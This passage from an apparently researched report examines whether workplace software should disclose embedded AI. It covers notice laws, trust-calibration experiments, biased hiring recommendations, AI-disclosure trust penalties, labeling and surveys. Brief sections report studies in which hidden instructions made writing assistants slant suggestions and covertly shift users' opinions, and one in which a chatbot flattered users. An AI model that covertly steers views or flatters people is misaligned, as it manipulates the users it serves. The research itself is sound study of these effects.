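Whether an expense flag must be disclosed depends on details that the claimant cannot see. A model that only compares a receipt with the amount claimed evaluates a document. If it also uses the employee's past claims to estimate how trustworthy the employee is, it evaluates a person, and a European vendor would have trouble denying that the model monitors workers' behavior. That would also be profiling, which rules out the Article 6(3) exemption. Claimants could therefore see the same "under review" status whether or not they have a right to notice. In Illinois, the duty to give notice depends mostly on how the employer uses the flag. An employer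 that counts flags in a disciplinary hearing must notify its staff, while one that uses them only to order the approver's queue could argue that it need not.

Suppliers get the least protection because most of these laws protect individuals and most suppliers are companies. Even in the EU, the European Commission treats software that assesses only companies as outside the categories that concern natural persons. Self-employed people are natural persons, and the draft counts an online platform that ranks them for customers as high-risk. It exempts tools that evaluate tender offers, provided they assess the proposal and do not in effect select or exclude the self-employed person who submitted it. A risk score assesses the supplier, so a vendor that intended it for freelancers as well as firms could not rely on that exemption. The small firm in the example could lose a contract because of out-of-date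 data, just as a freelancer could, but it would have no right under any of these rules to learn that a score existed.

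## Experiments on relying on a model one cannot see

The European Commission wants disclosure to help people calibrate their trust in AI. Experiments can measure calibration because researchers decide when the tool is wrong and can count how many people follow it anyway. But in nearly all of these experiments, participants knew the tool was making suggestions. When they failed to notice something, it was usually that the suggestions favored one side. The evidence about models that users don't know are there is therefore mostly indirect.

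### What calibrated trust means

Much of this research builds on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person would lose something if the agent failed. Reliance is what the person actually does, so an approver may distrust a program and still follow it because there is no time to do anything else.

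Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system too much. When it malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See also considered how finely trust varies. Trust has good resolution if it changes about as much as the machine's ability changes. It is specific if it applies to particular functions and situations rather than to the whole program. An approver with specific trust might rely on the expense program to add up receipts but doubt it when it flags a foreign hotel bill.

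People base their trust in a machine on its performance (how well it works), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it), and they use what they know of one to guess at the others. For example, an approver who mistakes a model's flag for the output of a fixed rule wrongly assumes that every flagged claim breaks that rule.

### Counting right and wrong flags separately

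*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured people's behavior instead of asking how much they trusted a tool. Stated trust does not show whether people rely on a tool at the right times. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Researchers have not agreed on one measure, but a useful one has to count separately how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

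In the invented expense company, the model flags 300 claims a month, and half of the flags are wrong. An approver who accepts a flag refuses the claim. The table compares four approvers.

| Approver | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags rejected | Correct decisions | Valid claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every flag for a broken rule | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 150 of 300 | 150 |
| Ignores the flags and pays everything | 0 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 150 of 300 | 0 |
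| Tosses a coin | 75 of 150 | 75 of 150 | 150 of 300 | 75 |
| Opens the receipts and judges nine in ten correctly | 135 of 150 | 135 of 150 | 270 of 300 | 15 |

The first three approvers are equally accurate overall, although one refuses 150 valid claims a month and another refuses none. The coin-tosser follows the flags half the time, and they are right half the time, so this approver is calibrated in a crude sense but still refuses 75 valid claims and pays 75 bad ones. Trusting the flags the right amount on average is not enough, because the approver has to work out which ones are wrong.

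Two measures in the literature also account for what people would have decided alone. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Suppose the approver, reading receipts without any flags, would have correctly passed 120 of the 150 valid claims, but passes only 90 of those 120 once the flags appear. Relative self-reliance is then 75%. Of the 60 employees wrongly refused, 30 lost their money because of the flags, and the approver would have refused the other 30 anyway.

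Most of the studies in the review had people decide in steps, typically answering both before and after they saw the advice. In office software, the flag arrives with the claim, and the claim reaches the approver only because it was flagged, so the company has no record of what the approver would have decided alone.

### What the approver would need to know

An approver who knew that half of the model's 300 flags were wrong would stop refusing claims automatically. They would need to know little more if they had time to open all 300 receipts, but if they had time for only 100, it would help a great deal to know which kinds of receipts the model tends to flag wrongly. Suppose that 100 of the flags are on receipts in foreign currencies and 80 of those are wrong, while 70 of the other 200 are wrong. If the approver checks 100 flags at random, judges them correctly and accepts the rest, about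 100 valid claims are still refused. If the approver checks the foreign-currency receipts instead, 70 valid claims are refused.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information about a model's reliability helps the people using it. The 272 participants judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000, using facts such as age, education and working hours. Most had help from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. People working alone got 78.0% right. Those who saw the model's answers got 79.0%, and those who were also told that the model was 80% accurate got 79.6%, but neither gain was significant. Showing how confident the model was in each answer raised the score to 82.5%, and showing its accuracy on similar individuals raised it to 81.5%. Both of these gains were significant, though the people working alone took part in a separate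 batch, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

The gains are small. The model alone would have scored 80%, and the best group beat it by one answer in 40. The researchers had chosen the model's eight mistakes so that the confidence or accuracy figure was suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. People who saw these figures were more likely to reject the mistakes with low figures, but also more likely to accept the ones with high figures. An expense vendor that adds a confidence figure to each flag would need to know that the figure is reliable.

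Explanations have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to switch to correct advice when the explanation gave examples than when it listed the features behind the advice. But people who saw examples kept their own correct answers less often than people who got no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The explanations made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. A line under the expense flag reading "unusual merchant for this trip" might have the same effect.

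### Influence that people do not notice

An approver could check a wrong flag against the receipt, but writing tools can influence people on matters of opinion, where there is no such record to check.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The other two groups used an assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused, much as Google's and Microsoft's email programs do. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Hidden instructions made it suggest text arguing that social media is good for society in one group and bad for society in the other.

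A separate panel of 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The assistant also shifted participants' opinions in a later survey, where 45% of the favorable group agreed that social media is good for society, against 35% of the control group. The survey shifts were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction.

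Laziness explains part of the result, since people who finished in under 160 seconds moved further toward the assistant's view than those who spent four to six minutes. But the slower writers moved too. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the assistant's suggestions.

Only 10% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with their own view, and 30% noticed when it disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues made the slant strong to find out what such a tool could do. An ordinary commercial assistant might have a weaker effect, or a slant that nobody chose.

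A larger study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, confirms and extends the effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position afterward, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who did not. Roughly three quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

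Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that about 30% of participants used none of the suggested words, but their views also shifted. Accepting text for convenience cannot explain that change. Dolan also reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than a fixed list of similar arguments, so the effect seems to depend partly on seeing the suggestions while writing.

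The researchers then tried warnings. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor who worked on both studies, says that the team told people before or after the task that the AI was biased, and that "nothing helped". This suggests that a general caution won't protect users. However, such a caution doesn't identify which sentence needs a second look, whereas an approver who learns that foreign receipts cause most of the false flags can act on that information.

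A manager who writes staff appraisals in an HR program is doing a task similar to the one in these two studies. If the program tends to suggest criticism, both the appraisal and the manager's opinion of the employee could become harsher. But the participants weren't writing about colleagues, and a manager who has worked with someone for years may be harder to sway than a participant with a mild opinion about social media.

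People can also overlook how much a tool has decided even when the tool has no particular slant. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), researchers showed users of a language model which choices in their joint work had come from the model. One participant was surprised at "how much the tool was making decisions without me explicitly stating them". Another agreed with the finished text but had not made the small decisions in it. These are only a few participants' comments, but they come from people who had chosen to use the model and knew they were using it.

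### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied how people choose job candidates to interview, a decision that embedded features often support. They gave 528 people in the United States job descriptions for 16 occupations, half well paid and half badly paid. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked beforehand that the other four looked equally qualified, and they signaled race through names and student societies.

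Each participant first chose without help and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI. In one round, the AI recommended one candidate from each group. In another, it favored one group about as strongly as real language models had in the researchers' tests, or favored the other group equally strongly. In the most extreme round, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers excluded some decisions, partly because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants, which left 1,526.

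Participants had to pick three of the four serious candidates, so they always chose two from one group and one from the other. For the well-paid jobs, they favored the white candidates in 49% of decisions without AI. This rose to 75% when the AI had the realistic bias toward white candidates, almost exactly the rate at which the AI favored them. It rose to 90% when the AI had the extreme bias, and fell to 9% when the AI was equally biased in the other direction.

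Participants' doubts about the tool gave them little protection from its influence. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favor white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though few participants had much of it. Participants who first took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that companies use in unconscious bias training, picked candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. However, no single comparison between the groups was statistically significant, so the test needs further research before it can be considered a remedy.

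Participants could reasonably have used the AI's recommendation to break a tie, because they had to choose three of four equally good candidates and lost nothing in quality by following it. The CVs also contained no evidence that the AI was wrong, whereas a false expense flag comes with a receipt that contradicts it. But real shortlists also contain many candidates who are hard to separate. If recruiters let a biased ranking break all those ties, the result is discriminatory even though each choice looks reasonable by itself, and a recruiter who fills one job at a time would struggle to see the pattern.

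### Whether a human approver is enough

Companies often answer concerns about AI by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. In University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. The experiments give good reason to doubt that this review is enough, because Wilson's participants, acting as the reviewers, reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly when it had realistic levels of bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason.

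In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people left about 60% of wrong advice uncorrected. If the expense approver did the same, 90 of the 150 valid claims would still be refused each month. The tasks differ too much for this to be a forecast, but it gives an idea of how many errors partial checking can miss.

Besides accepting a model's answer without checking it, which is called automation bias, people can also defer to the model after looking at the evidence themselves. In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy before seeing a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Having people commit to a judgment first is probably still worthwhile, because the company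 can then see how often they change it after seeing the software's answer.

A tool can also change how much evidence people demand. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes good claims from bad ones, while the decision threshold is how suspicious a claim must look before they refuse it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people test a hypothesis. Performance was the same, but the recommendations made people more ready to say yes, and their thresholds moved further with continued use. An approver who became more ready to say that yes, a claim is suspicious, might refuse more claims while distinguishing good from bad as well as before, and a yearly accuracy check could miss the change.

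Defenders of human review can fairly reply that most of these participants could not have reviewed anything properly. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Wilson's participants had four minutes, could not question the candidates and had no career at stake. A trained reviewer with enough time, access to the documents and authority to overrule the software ought to do better. Colorado will require roughly these conditions for meaningful human review. The slower writers in the study by Jakesch and colleagues were less affected, although people who choose to take longer may differ in other ways.

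In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, people who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds shifted just as much as everyone else's. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. In another study they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures under steady conditions, while less complacent people detected 18.7%. A company that picks its most skeptical employees as reviewers may therefore be disappointed.

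None of these experiments tested how trained reviewers with time and authority handle a biased or faulty tool, so the reply is plausible but untested. It also doesn't cover cases that never reach a reviewer, such as claims the program pays or CVs nobody reads.

Human review may also determine who gets blamed. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning their courses with an adviser. Some advisers missed an invalid choice, which an AI assistant caught in some versions of the exercise. Every student ended up with a correct schedule. Students who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less, but they did not trust the AI more for catching it. The study did not test mistakes by the AI, but it suggests that people who cannot check the advice judge the human they deal with. Claimants whose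 valid claims are refused would probably blame the approver, who may not know that a model was involved.

### When nobody knows there is a model

Experiments that hide the model from people doing a work task are hard to find. Even for consumer apps, Kraishan (2026) notes in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, there has been little research on whether people recognize AI features, and studies of acceptance usually assume they do. Kraishan analyzed 1.48 million reviews of 422 popular apps and found that 47.4% of the apps had AI features, but only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. This is consistent with many users not noticing the AI but does not prove it, since a reviewer may know about a feature and choose to write about something else, such as the price.

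Without a direct test, the likely effects of hiding a model can only be inferred from what participants in the other experiments had that users of an embedded feature lack. Participants knew that a tool was advising them, which gave them a reason to doubt the advice. That is weaker protection than it sounds, since warnings did little for people writing with biased suggestions. But an approver who sees a "Policy check" mark may not even think of it as advice.

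Hiding the model also removes any chance to learn its typical errors. In the study by Behzad and colleagues, the useful information was about the individual case, such as how confident the model was or how well it did with similar people. An approver who believes the software applies a fixed rule has no reason to ask for either, and would more likely ask which rule the claimant broke.

The same participants found out after every decision whether they had been right, and still did only slightly better than the model. The expense approver finds out only if a claimant protests. This lack of feedback can also mislead the vendor. If approvers refuse every flagged claim and the vendor counts each refusal as a confirmed violation, its records will show that all 300 flags were right. Training the next version of the model on those records would teach it to repeat the current version's mistakes.

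Hiding a model could also do some good. Behzad and colleagues cite a long line of research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake. People who don't know that a score comes from a model can't reject it for that reason, so hiding the model might lead them to accept more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Kraishan's review data offer similar evidence. Apps with AI features had lower ratings on average, but the relationship reversed once the analysis accounted for whether reviews mentioned AI and for other review characteristics. Extra acceptance helps and harms equally often when a flag is right half the time, but it could be a net gain with a more accurate tool.

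A direct test would give three groups of approvers the same claims and flags. One group would be told that the flags came from a fixed rule, another that they came from a model, and the third nothing about their source. The researchers would count the correct flags each group accepted and the incorrect ones it rejected. They would have to mislead some participants until the end, but this is no great obstacle, since Wilson and colleagues also concealed the purpose of their study and explained it afterwards.

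## Experiments on telling people that AI is involved

In many experiments, researchers show people the same advice or text, tell some of them that it came from AI, and compare the reactions. In most of these experiments, people who see the label trust the person who used the AI somewhat less. The label does much less to help people use the output well, because it doesn't identify which outputs are wrong.

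### How a label can raise or lower reliance

Two older studies seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people moved their own estimates further toward advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

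The 2015 study varied whether people had seen the algorithm perform, and everyone knew which forecasts came from it. Logg and colleagues varied the label, and their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues note that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing one err.

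People may therefore place extra trust in an algorithm at first and lose it once they see errors. If the invented expense company labeled its flags "AI" on the day it introduced them, approvers might accept more of them. After a month of opening receipts and finding half the flags wrong, they might ignore them all, including the 150 a month that are right.

### The cost to the person who discloses

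Newer experiments mostly test how people judge someone who admits to using AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, professors at the University of Arizona, ran 13 such experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's own account, reports that trust fell in every one. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Job applicants who admitted using AI for a cover letter were also trusted less.

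Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell among participants who used AI often. The loss was greatest when somebody else exposed the AI use, so not disclosing it preserves trust only if nobody finds out.

Schilke and Reimann think that people lose legitimacy, the sense that they are doing their job properly, when they disclose AI use. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), splits legitimacy into typicality (whether the practice is normal), commitment (whether the person is making an effort) and authenticity (whether the work is sincerely the person's own). They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in HR who said she used ChatGPT to screen applicants and draw up a shortlist. Of the 130, 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate, and one wrote that the acquaintance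 was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". The researchers questioned only those 76 in detail and defined each kind of concern for them, so the answers don't show how often people would raise these objections unprompted.

In the next experiment, 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read the managing director's letter dismissing a coworker. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a drop of 15%, or nearly half a standard deviation. A further experiment found the same pattern.

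The results are consistent with people first seeing AI use as unusual, then doubting the effort and sincerity of the person who used it. But the experiments varied only the disclosure, so the evidence for the order of these steps is correlational. The effect may also depend on the task, since people probably expect more personal care in a dismissal letter than in a summary of hotel receipts. An approver who disclosed using AI for the summary might therefore lose less trust.

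### Groups in which the penalty disappears

If the penalty arises because AI use seems unusual, it should shrink where AI use is common. Schilke and Reimann expect this, although they say in an article published by the University of Arizona that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. Two studies from 2026 suggest that it can.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment on code review, in which programmers check each other's work. Labeling code as AI-assisted changed neither the reviewers' opinion of the code nor their view of how competent or lazy its author was. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues found that disclosure lowered ratings of a programmer's competence by 0.31 standard deviations, and the new study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size. The researchers did not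 ask reviewers whether they had seen the label, so some may have missed it. Among reviews with written comments, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the label was present and 7 of 236 when it was absent.

In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew that a language model had been involved. Readers who were unsure who had written a summary looked for robotic phrasing instead of judging the science. Many of these experts already believed that researchers should disclose AI use, so they may have been rewarding honesty.

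A typical HR or finance department probably lies somewhere between these experts and the people who read the dismissal letter. In the 13 experiments, using AI often was not enough to remove the penalty, so a workplace's shared view of what is normal may matter more than individual experience. Culture may matter too, and Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) point out in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* that the main experiments on the penalty used American, Dutch and British participants.

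### Trust in a person and reliance on an output

People can trust someone less for disclosing AI use without using the output any worse. Kim and colleagues' study of course advising separates the two clearly, because every student got a correct schedule. When no AI was involved, students rated the trustworthiness of an adviser who had made a mistake at 63.9 out of 100, and that of an adviser who had not at 84.6. When the adviser used an AI assistant that caught any mistake, the scores were 67.3 and 83.3. When the assistant stepped in automatically, the adviser who had made a mistake scored somewhat higher, at 72.6, but the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that students gave the assistant no extra credit partly because it was always right and never showed how sure it was, which left them little to judge it by.

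*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which news readers found articles with an AI label less trustworthy but still rated them accurate and fair. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that, in a representative British sample, an AI label made the same article seem less accurate and had limited other effects.

An "AI" label would not help either if it only made the expense approver a little warier of every flag. Half the flags are wrong, so the company would pay about one more improper claim for every valid claim that the label saved from rejection.

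Claimants, by contrast, have no output to rely on. Telling them about the model can reduce their trust in the company, but it also lets them ask whether the model made a mistake. It may also change how they behave. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real online task and told some that AI would evaluate their work and others that humans would. People with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was of lower quality than that of people with a human evaluator who produced the same amount. They also used more outside tools, including language models, although this did not seem to explain the difference. Employers in Illinois and Colorado have to give notice of some AI evaluations, and this experiment suggests that they should watch how their staff behave afterwards.

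### A bare label compared with information about performance

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. They saw either no label, a label identifying the chatbot as AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or that warning with a description of the effects. The AI label did not change people's opinions of the chatbot, perhaps because most already knew it was an AI. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

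These warnings described a general fault, but the income-guessing study by Behzad and colleagues also tested information about individual answers. Participants who saw only the AI's answers in effect had a bare label, since they knew the answers came from AI. The figure for the AI's accuracy on similar people came from a second, simpler model that the researchers trained on the first model's mistakes. The second model was only 66% accurate.

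The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people would follow the AI, compared with seeing only its answers. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, for example from 3:1 to 6:1. The values come from Behzad and colleagues' regression results.

| | Told "80% accurate" | Shown confidence | Shown accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, with a low figure | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
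| AI wrong, with a high figure | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

People in the "80% accurate" group saw no figures for individual cases. Their odds of following the AI rose by about the same factor whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong answers were not statistically significant. The overall accuracy rate seems to have worked as a general recommendation to follow the AI. The figures for individual cases were more useful, except when they were misleadingly high. Participants who saw these figures did not report understanding the AI any better than the others.

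### Repeated notices and the sparkle icon

A label can work only if people see it, understand it and think it matters to the decision. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) sets out these steps and cites earlier research on warning fatigue, in which people who repeatedly see the same warning stop noticing it. Notices about AI seem especially prone to this because programs often attach the same sentence to every output, whatever the topic or risk. An approver who saw "AI-generated, may contain errors" on 300 claims a month would have little reason to read it by the second week.

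A notice that AI can make mistakes tells most people little they don't already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that most knew generative AI makes mistakes. Many said they checked its output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. People may check less often than they say, and there is no obvious online source for checking a risk score inside a purchasing program.

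Many programs mark AI features with a small sparkle icon instead of words. Studies of whether users understand the icon are hard to find. *Imposing AI* (2025) looks more generally at how programs present AI features and finds that they often do so in a promotional way. One program offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, in the menu bar, in a pop-up tip, in a prompt and whenever the user selected text. LinkedIn gave more than half the space in one view to a message window and a banner for an AI feature. The paper also argues that the designs give AI positive associations that conflict with an understanding of how the features work.

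A sparkle icon suggests magic and gives no hint that the output may be wrong. Vendors also tend to put it on buttons that start a feature, because they want people to press them. A model that automatically fills in a column of expense scores has no button, so the features that most need a mark may be the least likely to get one.

### Why workers do not volunteer it

The trust penalty gives workers a reason to hide their AI use, but they often give researchers more ordinary reasons. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers. Sixteen of them (39%) disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and five (12%) disclosed it openly from the start. Nine told clients but stressed that AI had only a supporting role, eight decided case by case, and three never disclosed it. Most of those who kept quiet did so because they thought AI was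 too common to mention and raising it would be awkward, not because they feared the client's reaction. One said "it's weird if you have to discuss with your boss which software you use".

Workers also assumed that clients already knew about their AI use. Nearly two thirds believed clients could usually recognize AI work, but clients rated their own ability to do so at only 3.1 out of 5. In the surveys that followed, 25.9% of clients expected workers to disclose AI use without being asked, but 8.6% of workers said they would.

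Researchers showed 100 other freelancers the clients' written policies, and the freelancers often misread them, especially those that allowed AI for "minor" or "major" tasks. Workers were more willing to disclose their AI use when a policy encouraged it. When a policy banned AI, clients expected workers to report any breach, but workers often reasoned that a report would only prove their misconduct. A company might therefore learn more about how its staff use AI by permitting some uses than by forbidding all of them.

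Freelancers have no IT department and may differ from employees in other ways, but embedded features probably make the problem worse. One participant compared AI to Microsoft Office, which nobody would think of declaring. Office now contains AI, so an employee can use a model without feeling that they chose to. Employees who don't know about a feature can't disclose it.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) studied Microsoft employees and describe how recipients of work need information about AI use that senders are penalized for disclosing. They cite a survey in which 38% of American desk workers had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work, and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. A bare statement that AI helped would not save the recipient much of that time, because it doesn't identify which parts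 the sender has checked.

### Label everything, or only what matters

Some people would label every AI feature, and others only those that a decision depends on. One argument for labeling everything is that labeling only some items changes how people judge the rest. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some posts lead people to trust the others more, because they assume that someone has checked them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain how the labeling works. An approver who is used to seeing "AI" on some columns would have even more reason to assume that an unlabeled "Policy check" is a fixed rule.

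Selective labeling also requires someone to decide which uses matter, and people disagree about that. The freelancers considered drafting emails a minor use of AI, but their clients considered it a major one if the email went to a customer. In business software, the vendor would often decide. For example, the expense vendor might call its flag a minor aid to the approver, but the employee waiting for $900 might disagree.

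Those who prefer selective labels can point out that people tire of labels and that others may trust them less even for having AI proofread their work. Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder" in which trivial uses would need no notice, supporting uses a short note, and substantial uses an account of what the AI did. Fully automated work might need advance approval or an audit. They argue that a yes-or-no disclosure hides these differences and leads people to report both too much and too little. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that social media labels identifying a post only as AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Labels warning that a post might mislead were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

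Short online experiments cannot settle this dispute. They measure first impressions well because researchers assign the label at random and can attribute any difference to it. They can detect the implied truth effect, which shows up within a single session, but not fatigue, which builds up over weeks of ordinary work. They may therefore make labeling everything look better than it would be in an office. They also mostly involve strangers, and a manager's staff may forgive a disclosure that would put off someone reading about an imaginary director.

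The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company can tell people about a feature without putting a notice on every screen. It could list all its AI features on a page open to staff and claimants, and reserve on-screen notices for when someone is about to refuse a claim or reject a candidate. People who never open the list would still be prone to the implied truth effect. The notices could also vary by case. On a foreign hotel bill, the approver in the earlier example might read that 80 of the last 100 such flags were wrong, and on a domestic one that 70 of the last 200 were. Approvers would have more reason to keep reading such notices than one that never changes.

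## What surveys and public registers show about unnoticed AI

Experiments can show how people react to an AI feature, but not how many people use one at work without knowing it. Surveys and public registers come closer to measuring this, though respondents can report only the features they know about, and officials can register only the systems they recognize as AI. Most survey and register totals are therefore minimums, and a total can rise simply because people have become better at noticing AI.

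### What the public recognizes as AI

In late 2024, Gallup, working with Telescope, an organization that promotes responsible AI, asked nearly 4,000 US adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were not sure. Gallup also asked about six kinds of product: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shops. In the same week, 99% had used at least one of them and 83% at least four. Gallup (2025) announced in January that almost two thirds of Americans were unaware of using AI, a figure that combines those who said no with those who were unsure.

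The gap depends on Gallup's decision to count all six products as AI. Someone who checks tomorrow's weather on a phone may reasonably doubt that this is "using" AI. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are more clearly AI, and 35% of the people who said they had used no AI had used one that week, or about one in six American adults.

Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* used a quiz. Many Americans knew of common uses of AI, but fewer could identify it in all six of the quiz's examples. A quiz tests general knowledge, so someone who passes it may still not notice AI in software they use every day.

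### What workers and managers report

Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 US workers in the fall of 2025 (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026, *How Americans are using AI at work*, Associated Press). About 12% said they used AI in their job every day, roughly a quarter at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year. In 2023, 21% used it at least occasionally.

Surveys like this one mix up use and awareness. Suppose that 800 of a firm's 1,000 employees file claims through an expense program that contains an AI model, and 200 of them know about the model. If nobody uses any other AI, a survey will show AI use at 20%. If the vendor then adds an "AI" label and 300 more of them notice it, the next survey will show 50%, although nobody's work has changed. Some of the increase that Gallup measured may have happened this way, but much of it probably reflects the spread of chatbots, which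 people rarely use without realizing it.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking what the software does. The OECD did this in a 2025 paper on algorithmic management, which is software that does some of a manager's tasks, such as assigning work or monitoring staff. It surveyed more than 6,000 middle managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but many worried that nobody was clearly accountable for the results or that they could not explain them.

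A manager can say that software assigns the shifts without knowing how it works. But the OECD counted these tools whether or not they contained AI, so a fixed scheduling rule counts the same as a trained model. The figures show how many firms let software direct workers, but not how much of that software is AI. The OECD also asked managers rather than the workers the software directs, who may know less about it.

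### What vendors' surveys of organizations measure

The most specific figures on embedded AI come from a survey by Optro, formerly AuditBoard, which sells governance, risk and compliance software. Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps* reports that 56% of the surveyed organizations used AI embedded in vendors' tools, compared with 63% that used generative AI. Forty-four percent of respondents were concerned that employees were unaware of AI inside their tools, and only 34% of organizations kept a formal inventory of AI models.

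Optro's May press release (2026) says the respondents were more than 800 professionals in IT, security, audit and compliance. An article on Optro's research in Mid-East.Info puts the number at 822 and says they came from a global online panel. Optro's March release (2026) describes a similar group and has the same 82% figure for increased AI-enabled attacks, so both releases are probably based on one survey. Neither release includes the survey questions.

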